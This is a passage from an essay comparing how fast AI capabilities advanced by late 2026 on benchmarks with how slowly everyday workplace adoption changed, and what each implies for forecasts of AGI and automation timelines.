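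Not all forecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that one group's median forecast for 2025 was mostly right on benchmarks of AI research skills. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the group underestimated AI companies' revenue but overestimated how much the public would care about AI. Half of the group expected AI to surpass humans at every cognitive task by 2030, so their initial estimate of the pace was unusually high.

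People at the leading companies still report being surprised. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow AI development. One signatory, Stephanie Chan, wrote that she was surprised every few months, however often she updated her predictions. Another, Dawn Song, wrote that progress was itself accelerating. Song's claim is stronger, because repeated surprise shows only that someone keeps underestimating progress.

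### Two awakenings in December 2026

Suppose someone fell asleep in November 2022, a few days before ChatGPT's release, and woke in December 2026. Four years is far shorter than Murphy's 65-year sleeps. Before falling asleep, this person might have read in the summer 2022 survey that AI would write good high-school history essays in about 2025 and prove publishable theorems in about 2037.

A sleeper who woke up in an AI laboratory would find these forecasts far too cautious. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of capabilities. In a data insight from September 2026, it estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* then reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. That score was above the trend and five points above the previous record, a gain that would have taken about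 four months at the earlier rate.

Todd notes that AI has also progressed faster on this index since 2024 than it did before. But the index has no natural unit, so a gain of 14 points cannot be compared with a kitchen getting electric light. A different way of combining the benchmarks might also show a different amount of acceleration.

Even an eight-month sleep would have been long enough to miss a large change in AI performance on one reasoning test. In March, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, introduced a test on which people could solve every environment and the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). With a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, the model scored 100%.

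The gap of almost 30 points between the setups shows how much a model's score depends on the software around it. The rise from under 1% also overstates general progress somewhat, because people design new benchmarks around tasks that current models fail. Even so, anyone who fell asleep in March believing these puzzles were far beyond AI would have been wrong by November.

A sleeper who woke up at home would see much less change. The kitchen, the car and the phone would look familiar, and the main novelty would be a chatbot on the phone. The essay *Things Aren't Changing That Fast* (2026) suggests asking a dentist, a plumber or a schoolteacher how much AI has changed their work, and argues that the usual answer is "not much".

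Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports that 16% of US employees used AI daily in the third quarter of 2026, while 53% used it at least a few times a year. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that about a quarter of US businesses used AI. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37%.

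These figures measure different things. A small shop and a large bank each count as one business, so a quarter of businesses could employ much more than a quarter of workers. Employees may also use AI without their employer counting it. McKinsey's share could stay flat even if the effects grew at companies that had already reported one. But all three numbers would probably be higher if AI had changed most workplaces as much as it has changed benchmark scores.

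The essay quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who in about a month went from writing 80% of his code by hand to having AI agents help with 80% of it. A programmer who slept through the past four years would have to relearn the job, much like an office worker who slept from 1970 to 2005. The essay argues that people whose work has changed this much dominate public discussion of AI and mistake their own experience for everyone's. This is a fair warning about anecdotes from software companies, but it has no bearing on what the models can do.

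#### AI, the PC and the internet at the same age

A low rate of daily use can still be a high rate for a new technology. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming compared the early adoption of generative AI, the internet and the personal computer. In August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, about 39% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI. The rate was about 20% for the internet two years after it opened to general commercial traffic in 1995, and for personal computers three years after IBM launched its PC in 1981.

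At work, generative AI had spread only about as fast as the PC. The overall comparison also favors AI, because a PC cost thousands of dollars in today's money, while anyone with a phone or a computer could try ChatGPT for free. As with the charts of consumer technology, the result depends on the starting dates. Counting generative AI from the first large language models would add several years to its age.

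Trying a chatbot is also a much smaller step than buying a computer and learning to use it. Gallup found that more than half of employees used AI occasionally, but fewer than one in six used it every day. Early adoption of AI has been fast by historical standards, yet most people's working days could still look much the same.

### What each awakening says about the next few years

The two awakenings are useful for different forecasts. Forecasts of when AI will match the best researchers should rest mainly on its capabilities, but forecasts of when most jobs will change should give more weight to how people and companies use it, since organisations can take decades to adapt to a technology that already works.

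The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel relied on the first kind of evidence in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November 2026. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

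The argument depends on how closely other work resembles mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof in minutes, so developers can train a model on an enormous number of attempts. AI research also produces measurable results, but testing an idea for a new model can take weeks and a lot of computing power. A treatment for dementia takes years to test, so reaching expertise in every field by 2030 is a much bigger step than reaching it in AI research by 2028.

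Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, made a more modest prediction. On 25 November, he put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 above 50%, with 65% as a provisional estimate, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Legg uses the term to mean roughly an AI that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do, even if it doesn't match the best experts.

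In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published that same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a later median date of 2040 for full automation. Full automation covers all paid work, including physical jobs, so a forecaster has to consider robots, factories and adoption as well as benchmark scores. The second awakening is good evidence that full automation will take longer than matching experts at desk work.

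Yet Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. With a first guess of 1 in 300, the base-rate formula gives only 2.6% over a full ten years. So even the debater with later dates was giving far more weight to recent AI systems than to the long history without AGI.

Larger panels remain more cautious about dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey from April and May, found that the median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it did arrive by then, a median year of 2050. That is surprisingly late, since the survey's definition of AGI left out physical work, and researchers in 2023 had given 2047 for machines doing every task. The panel answered before the autumn's mathematical results, which changed Patel's mind.

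Experts on the same panel gave, on average, a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be at the level of electricity, and another 35% chance that it would be at the level of agriculture or higher. Among experts who had also answered the previous summer, expected impact had risen by only 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, although many benchmark scores had changed a great deal over that period.

Forecasts of narrower events have moved faster. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028 in three months. An automated coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. He changed his forecast mainly because AI agents had been completing longer programming tasks sooner than expected.

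By the end of 2028, the dates for Legg's forecast, Patel's forecast for AI research and Erdil's 20% chance will all have passed. The results will provide much less evidence about Erdil's 2040 date. Legg could be right about minimal AGI before 2028 even if most dentists and plumbers still work much as they do now, and a sleeper who woke in an ordinary kitchen could easily not notice it.
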